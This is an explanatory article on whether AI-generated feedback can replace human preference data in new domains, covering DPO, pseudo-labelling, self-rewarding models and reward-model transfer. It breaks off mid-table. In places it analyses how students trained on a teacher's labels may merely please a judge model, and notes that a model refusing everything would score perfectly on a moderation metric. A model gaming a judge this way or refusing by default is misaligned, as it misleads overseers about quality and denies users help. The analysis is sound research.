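# Can a language model's own feedback replace human preference data in new domains?

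## What is preference data, and what could take its place?

Preference data records which of two responses to the same prompt a person thought was better. Each choice becomes a training example for a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers use many thousands of these choices to turn a text predictor into an assistant, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People have supplied many such choices for some tasks, such as chat and summarising online posts, but hardly any for many others. Researchers are therefore testing whether a model can improve in those other domains without new human labels, by learning from its own judgements, its own confidence or the results of its own actions.

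A language model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model trained only to continue text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about an executive order, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers first correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. But this requires a right answer to imitate, and there rarely is one for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

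### From one choice to a trained model

A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which the prompt was a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person comparing the two preferred GPT-4's answer.

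The label records only which response was chosen, not whether the name, the caveat or the fuller sentence decided the choice. It is also relative. As Lambert notes, the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the other one on the screen. Some labelling interfaces let people record how strongly they prefer a response, for example on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training.

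From a collection of pairs, developers fit a reward model, which gives any response a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two responses. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the predicted chance that a person picks the Ramaphosa answer is 69%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Here the person picked the Ramaphosa answer, so the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. A difference of 1.8,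 for example, would give a probability of 0.86 and a loss of 0.15. Had the person picked the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the two scores hard in the other direction.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability, 0.69, as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. A score of 1.2 therefore does not mean that a response is good, and the formula cannot show when both responses are bad.

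The reward model then serves to train the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards responses with high scores. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to write the Ramaphosa answer, the penalty is 0.23, which reduces the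 reward from 1.2 to 0.97. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same kind of response to everything.

The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimisation or DPO, which does without the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), and then rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and wrote the reward in terms of the policy:

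r(x, y) = β log[policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss for a pair in which people preferred a to b becomes

−log sigmoid( β log[policy(a) / reference(a)] − β log[policy(b) / reference(b)] )

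Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. With β at 0.1, the odds between the two answers must shift by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, to reach the 0.69 of the example. Over a response of a hundred tokens, that is a change of only 0.08 per token in log probability.

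### When the prompts change

A policy may have to work in a different domain from the one its preference pairs came from. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, call the domain where human preferences exist the source domain. The target domain has prompts and responses, but nobody has labelled which response is better. The two domains can differ in style, topic or the unstated standards by which people judge responses.

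Their experiments use three such shifts. The first is from summarising informal Reddit posts to summarising news articles. The second is from a Reddit forum for engineering questions to one for cooking questions. They count this as a near shift because the question-and-answer format stays the same, though the topic and the way people argue for an answer change. In the third, the source pairs show which of two replies about cybercrime is safer, and the model must then respond safely to prompts about violence and physical injury.

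A reward model trained on engineering answers will still score advice on a collapsed soufflé. That score looks like any other, so only an experiment can show whether the model ranks cooking answers as cooks would.

The obvious remedy is to ask people about cooking too, but human preference data is expensive. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human preference pair at about $1.30, estimated from the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset. A pair that models write and label costs one to two cents. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones for a general helpfulness task. Buyers also have to keep paying, because pairs work best when the responses come from a recent version of the model in training, and they lose value as the model changes. Experts are both expensive and scarce. According to Lambert, buyers of mathematics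 and coding labels must reserve labellers weeks ahead. Some work is also too hard for people to judge unaided. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of long chains of reasoning and tasks at or above expert difficulty, where human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors.

### What could supply the signal instead

The Bradley-Terry and DPO losses are computed the same way whether a human or a machine chose the preferred response. A developer can therefore replace human labels with a machine's and run the same code, but how useful those labels are remains an open question.

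Yang and colleagues rank training methods by what people must keep providing while the model learns. At the lowest level, a person supplies a target for every example. Higher up, a reusable reward model, rubric (a list of written criteria) or judge (a language model instructed to score or compare responses) encodes people's standards. Higher still, the reward comes from the model's own statistics, stored reference answers or events in an environment. A slightly finer ordering is useful for preference labels.

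| Source of feedback | How a response gets its label or score | Human judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| New human labels | A person compares two responses | A fresh judgement for every pair |
| A teacher's labels | A different, usually stronger, model compares them | The teacher's own training, and the instructions in its prompt |
| The model's judgements under written criteria | The model in training grades its own responses against principles or a rubric | The criteria, and the human data behind the starting model |
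| Confidence or self-agreement | The probability the model gives its answer, or the share of repeated samples that agree | The choice of prompts, and the human data behind the starting model |
| Results of actions | Code passes its tests, a proof checker accepts a proof, a game ends in a win | The tests, rules and goals that people wrote |

In Constitutional AI, the best-known use of written criteria, Anthropic replaced human labels of harmlessness with a short list of principles. This work introduced the term RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which now covers any training in which a model gives the preference labels, whether that model is a teacher or the one being trained. Self-rewarding models, for example, grade their own responses.

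Agreement among a model's answers is the easiest of these signals to produce. For example, a developer can sample sixteen answers to one arithmetic question, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the samples that match it. This requires no human judgment or answer key, but it rewards the error when the most common answer is wrong. Results of actions don't have this weakness, because whether code passes a test doesn't depend on the probability the model gave to that code.

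This ordering is rough. If an expert must write a new test for every new task, training on test results uses more fresh human judgement than using a teacher with a one-line prompt. Yang and colleagues argue similarly that writing a separate reference answer for every task is close to supervising each example by hand, even when a program does the scoring.

The line between teacher feedback and self-generated feedback is sharper, though the word "synthetic" tends to hide it. In the experiments of Banerjee and colleagues, one model wrote the conversations and candidate responses, a second with 32 billion parameters (Qwen-3-32B) picked the winners, and three others with seven or eight billion parameters each were trained. On the synthetic pairs, the three models therefore learned from another model's judgement, not from a person's or their own. Karouzos and colleagues use a more direct form of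 teaching. A larger model writes a response to a prompt from the target domain, and the researchers simply mark it as better than the response already in the dataset. They describe this as passing the teacher's preferences on to the student. If the student then gives better cooking answers, the most likely explanation is that the teacher already had a fair idea of what people want from such answers. Whether the student could have learned to give them from engineering labels and its own judgement remains open.

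In most cases, the teacher got that idea from people. Rafailov and colleagues observed in 2023 that the language models then labelling synthetic preference data had been fine-tuned with human feedback, and that people also steered them with a written rubric. Today's strongest judges are commercial assistants or their open-weight counterparts, and Lambert reports that laboratories train the leading models extensively for judging because both the laboratories and their customers use them for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that under AI feedback, the preferences in the data trace back to whatever did the labelling rather than to a sample of people. The data still reflects human judgements, but it is hard to tell who made them or in which domain.

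According to Yang and colleagues, many self-trained judges still start from supervised training, use prompts that people wrote, and follow a judging format that people designed. An experiment in which a model grades itself, with no new human labels, may therefore still rely on many older ones.

### Three things "replace" can mean

Claims that a model can replace human preference data differ in what they would remove. Take the cooking assistant again.

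Replacing the labels means that a model picks the better of two answers about the soufflé, while people still decide what "better" means, such as safe to follow and possible in a home kitchen. Replacing the criteria means that the model also decides what makes a good cooking answer. It may come to favour long answers or restaurant techniques, and without a written standard nobody would notice. Replacing the final check means that nobody finds out whether cooks like the result. The only evidence is a high win rate from a judge model, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's response to a fixed reference response.

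How much is lost in each case depends on the role the human labellers played. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Labellers may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they may have their own authority to decide because they are a representative group.

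Coyne writes about human labellers, but the distinction applies fairly directly to models. In principle, a model can extend the designers' judgement well, and the designers can test it against their own labels. It can also give evidence about facts it knows. Evidence about a community's preferences is harder. A person can supply it by being part of a representative sample, but a model can only predict what such a sample would say, and somebody has to ask the people to find out whether the predictions are good. On this account, a model cannot take over people's authority, because it is not a member of the public whose preferences are at stake. So a developer who wants house style applied to a million answers loses little by giving up human labels, but one who wants to know what the public will accept from a chatbot still needs them.

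In published experiments, humans often do only a small part of the final check. Banerjee and colleagues had their judge label about 105,000 helpfulness pairs, voting 32 times on each with the responses in random order. On average, 91.9% of the votes matched the majority. The researchers note that this shows the judge is consistent, not that it reflects human preferences. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise but considerable bias. Repeated voting removes the noise but doesn't correct the bias.

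Banerjee and colleagues checked a separate judge, the one that computed their win rates, against two of the paper's authors, who labelled fifty comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues ran a similar check on sixty items in each question-answering domain, with three people per item. Their judge agreed with people 62–80% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 69–77% of the time. Samples this small would reveal a judge that was badly wrong, but not one with a small, consistent bias. On summaries, Banerjee and colleagues' two labellers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, barely more than chance, so it is hard to say what a correct label would be for that task.

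## Do preferences from one domain carry over to another, and can machine labels close the gap?

Human preferences from one domain can help a model in another, but how much they help varies widely with the model, the task and the training method. Labels from a stronger model improve results in the new domain further, at least when a machine judge scores them, but they can leave the model trained on them with only one way of writing. Karouzos and colleagues made the fullest comparison. They trained two base models (models that have only learned to continue text), Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and tested them on news summaries, cooking questions and prompts about violence.

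Besides supervised fine-tuning, they tried DPO and four other ways of learning from preferences. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) trains the model in a single stage to imitate the preferred response and make the rejected one less likely. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that train the policy against a reward model. GRPO compares each score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

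### From Reddit posts to news articles

The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on summaries. In each comparison, the judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, chose between Llama's summary and a human-written one.

| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts (%) | Win rate on news articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 |
| Supervised, human Reddit summaries | 59.57 | 36.07 |
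| DPO, human Reddit preferences | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| Supervised, teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.41 | 44.15 |
| DPO, teacher's Reddit summaries marked as better | 90.52 | 62.88 |
| Supervised, teacher's news summaries | 95.70 | 83.37 |
| DPO, teacher's news summaries marked as better | 95.79 | 78.50 |

After DPO on human Reddit preferences, Llama's win rate against human-written summaries was 32 points lower on news than on Reddit. The base model already had a 29-point gap, and DPO raised the win rate by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so most of the improvement carried over. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the 32-point gap as over-specialisation to the source domain, but DPO accounts for only 3 of those points. Part of the gap may also arise because news editors' summaries are harder to beat than Reddit users'.

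OLMo's results fit the over-specialisation account better. It started with similar win rates, 41.78% on Reddit and 39.14% on news. After supervised training on news summaries and then DPO on Reddit preferences, its win rate rose 49 points on Reddit, to 91.00%, and 21 points on news, to 60.40%.

A small gap between the Reddit and news win rates is a poor reason to choose a method, since a developer in the target domain cares about the win rate there. On Llama, GRPO's gap was under four points, much smaller than DPO's, but its win rate on news was practically the same as DPO's, at 58.78%. GRPO's gap was small because it won only 62.57% on Reddit. PPO did better on news than on Reddit, 59.69% against 44.30%, though its Reddit win rate was no higher than the base model's.

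Some of the shortfall on news disappears without machine labels. When the supervised stage used both Reddit and news summaries, and DPO then used the Reddit preferences, Llama's win rate on news was 68.50%. This requires no preferences about news, but it does need human-written news summaries. The order of training also matters, since supervised training on news first and Reddit second gave a win rate of 56.40% on news, compared with 35.22% for the reverse order.

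### A teacher's answers as labels

Pseudo-labelling means labelling target-domain data with a model's output and training on those labels. Here the labels came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a teacher nearly nine times the size of the Llama student. It wrote three summaries of each news article, with instructions to make them accurate, comprehensive, well-structured and suitably concise. Each of these summaries was then treated as better than the article's human-written one.

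Supervised training on those summaries gave Llama a win rate of 83.37% on news, the highest of any method on the full data. DPO on the corresponding pairs reached 78.50%, and KTO 83.01%. Imitating the teacher worked at least as well as learning from the comparisons, which suggests that the student mostly learned to write like the teacher rather than to tell a good news summary from a bad one. Pseudo-labels helped OLMo less. DPO with them won 72.26% on news, against 66.90% for DPO on Reddit preferences after supervised training on both domains.

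A good teacher might improve the student's writing on any topic. To measure this effect separately from the benefit of news data, Karouzos and colleagues had the same teacher summarise Reddit posts and trained Llama on those summaries. With DPO, Llama's win rate on news was 62.88%, 4.79 points higher than with human Reddit preferences. Using the teacher's news summaries instead added another 15.62 points. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from the relevance of the domain.

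One result in the table does not fit that conclusion. On Reddit posts, the student trained to imitate the teacher's news summaries had a win rate of 95.70%, while the student trained to imitate its Reddit summaries had only 72.41%. If matching the training domain to the test domain mattered most, the Reddit-trained student should have done better. The amount of news data is probably not the reason, because a tenth of it still gave 92.75% on Reddit. Perhaps the teacher writes fuller summaries for long news articles, and the judge rates such summaries higher in any domain.

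Training on that tenth of the data also worked almost as well on news. Supervised training had a win rate of 83.68%, KTO 84.38% and ORPO 82.58%, each slightly higher than with the full set, while DPO's fell by about a point and a half. A tenth of 287,000 articles is still a lot of text, but a teacher model can summarise it cheaply, so the volume of machine labels is not the method's main limitation.

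The control does not show whether the teacher has to be stronger, because none of the pseudo-labels came from the student.

### A judge that already preferred the teacher

A more basic problem with the win rates is that the evaluation uses new articles but repeats the contrast the student trained on. Pseudo-labelled training marks the human-written summary as the worse answer, and the evaluation measures how often a judge prefers the student's summary to a human-written one.

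Karouzos and colleagues also checked their pairs with GPT-5-nano, the judge that later computed the win rates. On 200 news pairs, it chose the teacher's summary over the human one 96.5% of the time, and the figure for cooking pairs was 97.5%. They take this as support for marking the teacher's answer as better. It also means a student could reach about 96% on news by copying the teacher perfectly, whatever readers think of the teacher's summaries. The 83.37% win rate may therefore measure how closely the student resembles a model whose output GPT-5-nano tends to choose.

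The judge could still be right. The human "summaries" of news articles are highlights, often a string of clipped sentences. For an article on food trends, the highlights mention using charcoal to "detox" but omit the article's advice against it. The pseudo-labelled model's summary includes the warning, so a careful reader might prefer it. But people checked the judge only on cooking and engineering questions, not on summaries, where pseudo-labelling made the largest difference. Asking people to compare the student trained with Reddit preferences directly to the one trained with pseudo-labels would have been more informative than either model's win rate.

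### One template for many articles

To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama model write sixteen summaries of each of 500 news articles. They converted each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated one minus the average similarity between the embeddings. The score is 0 if all sixteen summaries mean the same thing.

The score was 0.46 after supervised training on human Reddit summaries, 0.30 on human news summaries, and about 0.07 on pseudo-labels. Training on pseudo-labels with DPO, KTO or ORPO did no better, scoring 0.07 or 0.08. For summaries, some of this drop is harmless or even welcome, since sixteen summaries of one article should agree on the facts.

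Summarising different articles in the same way is harder to defend. The pseudo-labelled model opened its summaries of pieces about food fads, a Greek island and video technology in football with "The article discusses", then went on to what the author argues, advises or describes. The model trained on Reddit preferences gave each of the three summaries a distinct voice. The pseudo-labelled model had picked up the template from its teacher and used it at almost the same rate. An exact search found it in about 10% of the model's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but in only 0.2% of the human ones.

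A judge that reads one summary at a time cannot detect this, because each is fluent on its own. The labels don't inevitably cause this damage. Training a reward model on the same pseudo-labelled pairs, then training the policy against it with GRPO, gave a diversity score of 0.25 and a win rate of 80.19% on news. GRPO trains the student on its own summaries, and the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point, which may be why it copies less of the teacher's phrasing.

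### Cooking questions and violent prompts

For cooking questions, the gap between source and target was close to zero under almost every method. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that general signs of helpfulness transfer more easily than style does. But the base model's results suggest that training on engineering preferences simply had no measurable effect on cooking performance. Llama won 61.37% of cooking comparisons before any training and 61.45% after DPO on engineering preferences. Pseudo-labels raised the win rate to about 76%.

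The ordinary judge also missed that some answers sounded more like safety advice than cooking advice, which a cook would probably notice. When one user asked why recipes put chopped celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey, the model trained on engineering preferences explained that they stop the bird sticking and soak up fat that might smoke or catch fire. To penalise such answers, the researchers wrote a second judging prompt that asked for a professional culinary persona and common kitchen terms. Under this judge, the engineering-trained DPO model fell to 57.62%, while the pseudo-labelled one rose from 75.52% to 79.00%.

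This is decent evidence that the generic judge overstated the transfer, by about four points, but weaker evidence that pseudo-labels taught the student how cooks talk. The win rate also depends on the human reference, a casual Reddit comment, which a judge that favors a professional persona will mark down. In the turkey example, the reference just recommends roasting potatoes under the bird. The volunteers who checked the generic judge needed no knowledge of cooking, so their agreement with it doesn't settle the question. The domain-aware judge also applies a standard that the researchers wrote themselves, which is a small piece of human preference data about cooking.

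The results were most striking in the safety experiment, which measured the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. Base Llama scored 38.40% on cybercrime prompts and 32.90% on prompts about violence and physical harm. GRPO with a reward model trained on human cybercrime preferences raised these scores only to 43.90% and 39.50%, while GRPO with a reward model trained on pseudo-labels for violence raised them to 99.80% and 95.60%.

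Human safety preferences can still transfer between domains. With GRPO, Llama barely learned to be safe about cybercrime, so there was little to carry over. On OLMo, training with KTO on human cybercrime preferences alone raised the score on violence from 48.22% to 76.49%, while DPO on the same data reached 58.12%. KTO may have done better because it treats the safer response as desirable in itself, whereas DPO learns only which response in a pair is safer.

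The near-perfect scores also owe much to human-written instructions. The teacher's prompt for this task told it to decline harmful requests firmly, avoid judging the user, and redirect towards safe alternatives. In effect, the student learned this short policy from the teacher's examples. The moderation score does not measure whether the answers were useful, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. The result also did not hold under every method. OLMo scored 95.64% on violence after supervised training on pseudo-labels, but further DPO on the same kind of data cut that to 63.14%.

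### How well do reward models transfer?

Reward models allow a cleaner test of whether preferences carry over than policies do, because a policy's win rate depends partly on how well it writes. The researcher shows the reward model two responses and checks whether it gives the higher score to the one that the dataset marks as better. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test with labels from a weak model in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They split a preference dataset in half and trained a small reward model on one half with the original labels. The small model then labelled the other half, and a larger model learned from those labels alone. They tested the larger model on other datasets with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness, without giving it any examples from them. In the pseudo-labelling experiments, by contrast, the labeller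 was much stronger than the student and worked in the target domain.

The next table shows accuracy after training on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness. The small model has one billion parameters and the large one has eight billion. Anthropic Helpful also contains human preferences, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4.

| Reward model, trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 (%) | Anthropic Helpful (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
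|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original labels | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Large, small model's labels | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Large, small model's labels, with ANCHOR | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Large, original labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |

The large model with weak labels does fairly well on the dataset it was trained on, but little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Even with the original labels (bottom row), it gets only 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, while the same model trained directly on Anthropic Helpful gets 72.64%. Training on the other dataset lowers the score by nearly twelve points, even though both datasets are meant to capture helpfulness.

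Le and colleagues separate the two sources of error across all their tests on unfamiliar datasets. The total shortfall is the accuracy of a model trained on the target's own labels minus the accuracy of the model with weak source labels. They split it by inserting a model trained on the source's original labels in the middle:

shortfall = (target labels − original source labels) + (original source labels − weak source labels)

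On average, the term in the first bracket was 5.22 points and the term in the second was 1.15 points with ordinary training. At least among these datasets, then, where the preferences came from mattered far more than how good the labels were, and better labels in the source domain would not have helped much.

ANCHOR, the remedy they propose, reduces the smaller part. The idea is that the large model starts with a broad sense of what makes text good or bad, and that training on one dataset distorts it. During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same responses. The loss becomes

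weak-label loss + λ × average squared distance between the two models' hidden states

Hidden states are the numbers a network computes for each token before its output, here in the last layer. The added term lets the model learn the new preferences but penalizes changes in how it represents the responses. The penalty is small (λ = 0.0001), and larger ones did worse. ANCHOR reduced the shortfall from weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23 and increased training time by about 14%. In the table, the large model trained with ANCHOR does about as well as one trained on the original labels. Stopping training early or limiting the size of the update also helped, but less consistently.

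ANCHOR can't supply preferences that the source data lacks. With another model family, Qwen3, the small model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 59.43% on Anthropic Helpful. The large model with ANCHOR scored 56.82%, and changing the penalty strength or the layer did not fix the shortfall. The large model trained on the original labels scored 58.40%, also below the small one. The two datasets differ in many ways, so it is hard to say which difference causes the problem. For instance, preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

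*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why some datasets transfer better. It predicts that a reward model needs wide margins between the scores of good and bad responses, and training comparisons that connect to the test comparisons. In an experiment with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, the Stanford Human Preferences data (the source of the cooking questions) connected best to UltraFeedback's test comparisons. UltraFeedback's own training pairs still gave higher accuracy because they produced wider margins. A developer could check both properties before choosing a source dataset, though four datasets are too few for this to be a dependable guide.

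Machine labels from the target domain can also train a reward model. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tried this for generated music. A reward model trained only on machine labels agreed with real preferences about musicality 71.0% of the time. Fine-tuning it on real preferences raised agreement to 75.2%, hardly more than the 75.0% from training on real preferences alone. The machine labels had made the model overconfident. When the developers softened the labels so that none counted as completely certain, agreement after fine-tuning rose to 77.8%. Machine labels were therefore useful in addition to human ones, but only once softened, and human labels from the target domain still added several points.

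### When the prompt itself changes the standard

What counts as a good answer often changes in a new domain, and users may say what they want. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models adjust. For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, language models wrote four responses that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a prompt to suit each response. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", for example, a terse, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

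A reward model that applies one fixed standard of quality will fail here, because the best response changes with the prompt. The best of 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the right response from a pair 69.97% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a general model about thirty times larger than the Skywork model, did best at picking the right response from four when prompted to rank them. It was right 49.27% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. But it gave the same ranking for three paraphrases of a prompt only 16% of the time, against 58% for the Skywork model.

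These scores measure agreement with labels that language models made. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand, but no users said which response they wanted, and the responses differ only in style. The benchmark is easier in one respect than a real change of domain, because the prompt states the standard, while a cook asking about a soufflé rarely explains what makes a good cooking answer. A reward model that often misses an explicit request for plain language is unlikely to infer the unstated conventions of a new field.

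### The reward inside a DPO policy

A policy trained with DPO already contains an implicit reward, the log ratio in the DPO formula. This reward is an attractive source of labels for a new domain because it needs no teacher or separate reward model. For example, a developer can sample two answers to an unlabelled cooking question, compute the ratio for each, and treat the answer with the higher ratio as preferred.

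The implicit reward is often less accurate than an explicit reward model built from the same language model. On RMGAP, an explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family picked the right response 62.68% of the time, compared with 55.38% for the DPO policy of the same size and family. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same preferences. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on other datasets the implicit reward was 3 points worse on average and 7 at worst. It also did worse when both were trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news. The same labellers had judged both sets, so a change of labellers can't explain that result.

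Learning to recognise good answers evidently doesn't require learning to write them, so the greater difficulty of writing them doesn't seem to explain why a DPO policy's implicit reward does poorly. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The implicit reward told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model, but the same policy could not produce a single valid route.

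Their own explanation concerns what each kind of reward learns from a training pair. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state for the whole response, which largely reflects meaning. Suppose that training changes only the final scoring layer. After one small step on a pair, the score of some new response changes in proportion to

h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

where h is the hidden state and the dot measures how closely two of them align. A new response gains if its meaning is closer to the preferred response than to the rejected one, even if it shares no words with either.

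The implicit reward is a sum over individual tokens, so it depends on a response's exact wording. Raising the probability of "yes" at some point in a response takes probability away from alternatives such as "certainly", so an answer with the same meaning can lose reward. In the simplest case, with one-token responses and fixed hidden states, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward learns nothing about tokens outside the training set. Each training step changes only the weights of the two tokens in the pair, so the difference in reward between two unseen tokens stays at zero and accuracy on them stays at exactly 50%.

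The difference was even larger in an experiment with longer responses. The researchers trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over responses that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They then tested the models on paraphrases like "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, so they almost always preferred the disagreement.

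The differences are smaller with real data, and one is reversed. Razin and colleagues trained six language models on 2,000 chat preferences from UltraFeedback. On new chat pairs, the explicit reward was right 75.2% of the time and the implicit reward 64.6%. When they paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, the figures fell to 66.5% and 60.2%. But on mathematics and code, the implicit reward did better, at 72.0% against 62.1%. They did not establish why. So the implicit reward is weaker when the wording changes but the subject stays roughly the same, and not necessarily weaker when the subject changes completely.

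Neither the explicit nor the implicit reward transferred from mathematics to general chat and code. After training on 1,000 mathematics preferences, both were about 97% accurate on similar problems. On chat and code, the explicit reward was right 50.5% of the time and the implicit one 51.7%, both close to chance. Preferences for correct solutions apparently contain little information about what makes a good conversation.

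Even a weak implicit reward can be somewhat useful for further training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with DPO on UltraFeedback. They then trained it further on its new responses to a different set of prompts, labeled by either its own implicit reward or a separate explicit reward model. Before this further training, the model won 10.09% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a test of instruction following. After two rounds, it won 11.13% with the implicit reward and 13.86% with the explicit one. Both rewards were trained on GPT-4's labels, however, so even the smaller gain depended on them.

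## How does a model train on its own judgements?

A model can write several answers to a prompt, grade them itself, and then learn to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest-graded one. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, and later researchers changed how the model grades and how much human seed data it starts with. Other language models usually rate the model's answers much higher after this training, but tests with known correct answers show smaller gains and some losses. Only one of six studies of the method trained a model on prompts from a domain its seed data didn't cover.

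### The self-rewarding loop

The model has to be able to both answer prompts and grade answers. It learns both skills from seed data, a starting set of human-labelled examples. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote and ranked the answers. They used 3,200 top-ranked answers as examples of answering and built 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant contains rankings but no scores or reasons for them, so the researchers had a model fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers write both, and kept only the gradings that agreed with the human rankings.

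Each round then has five steps:

1. A language model reads eight example prompts and writes a new one.
2. The model in training writes four responses to it.
3. The same model grades each response three times, and the average becomes its score.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, unless the scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

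The grading prompt contains a five-point rubric. A response earns one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge.

Suppose the prompt asks why a cheese soufflé collapsed, and the model grades its four responses as follows (the scores are invented).

| Response | Three scores | Average |
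|---|---|---|
| 1. Two sentences blaming under-beaten egg whites or a cool oven | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| 2. One line blaming a cool oven | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
| 3. Three paragraphs on the history of the soufflé, with one tip at the end | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 |
| 4. A long list of causes, with advice to open the oven every few minutes to check | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 |

Response 4 becomes the preferred answer and response 3 the rejected one, and the other two are not used. But response 4 advises opening the oven early, which can make a soufflé fall. A model that makes this error when it writes probably also fails to detect it when it grades, so training on this pair would make the model more likely to repeat the advice.

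The pair is still useful because it trains the model to prefer an answer about the collapse to one about history. The model could already write both kinds, and training makes it write the better kind more often. The rejected responses seem to matter. When Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 responses with perfect scores to the supervised training data instead of training on pairs, the model won 29% of comparisons with the original fine-tuned model and lost 30%.

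### Three rounds with Llama 2

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a Meta model trained only to continue text. They count training on the seed data as the first of three rounds, so the model learned from its own judgements in only two. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Average length of answers | Judge's agreement with human rankings (%) |
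|---|---|---|---|
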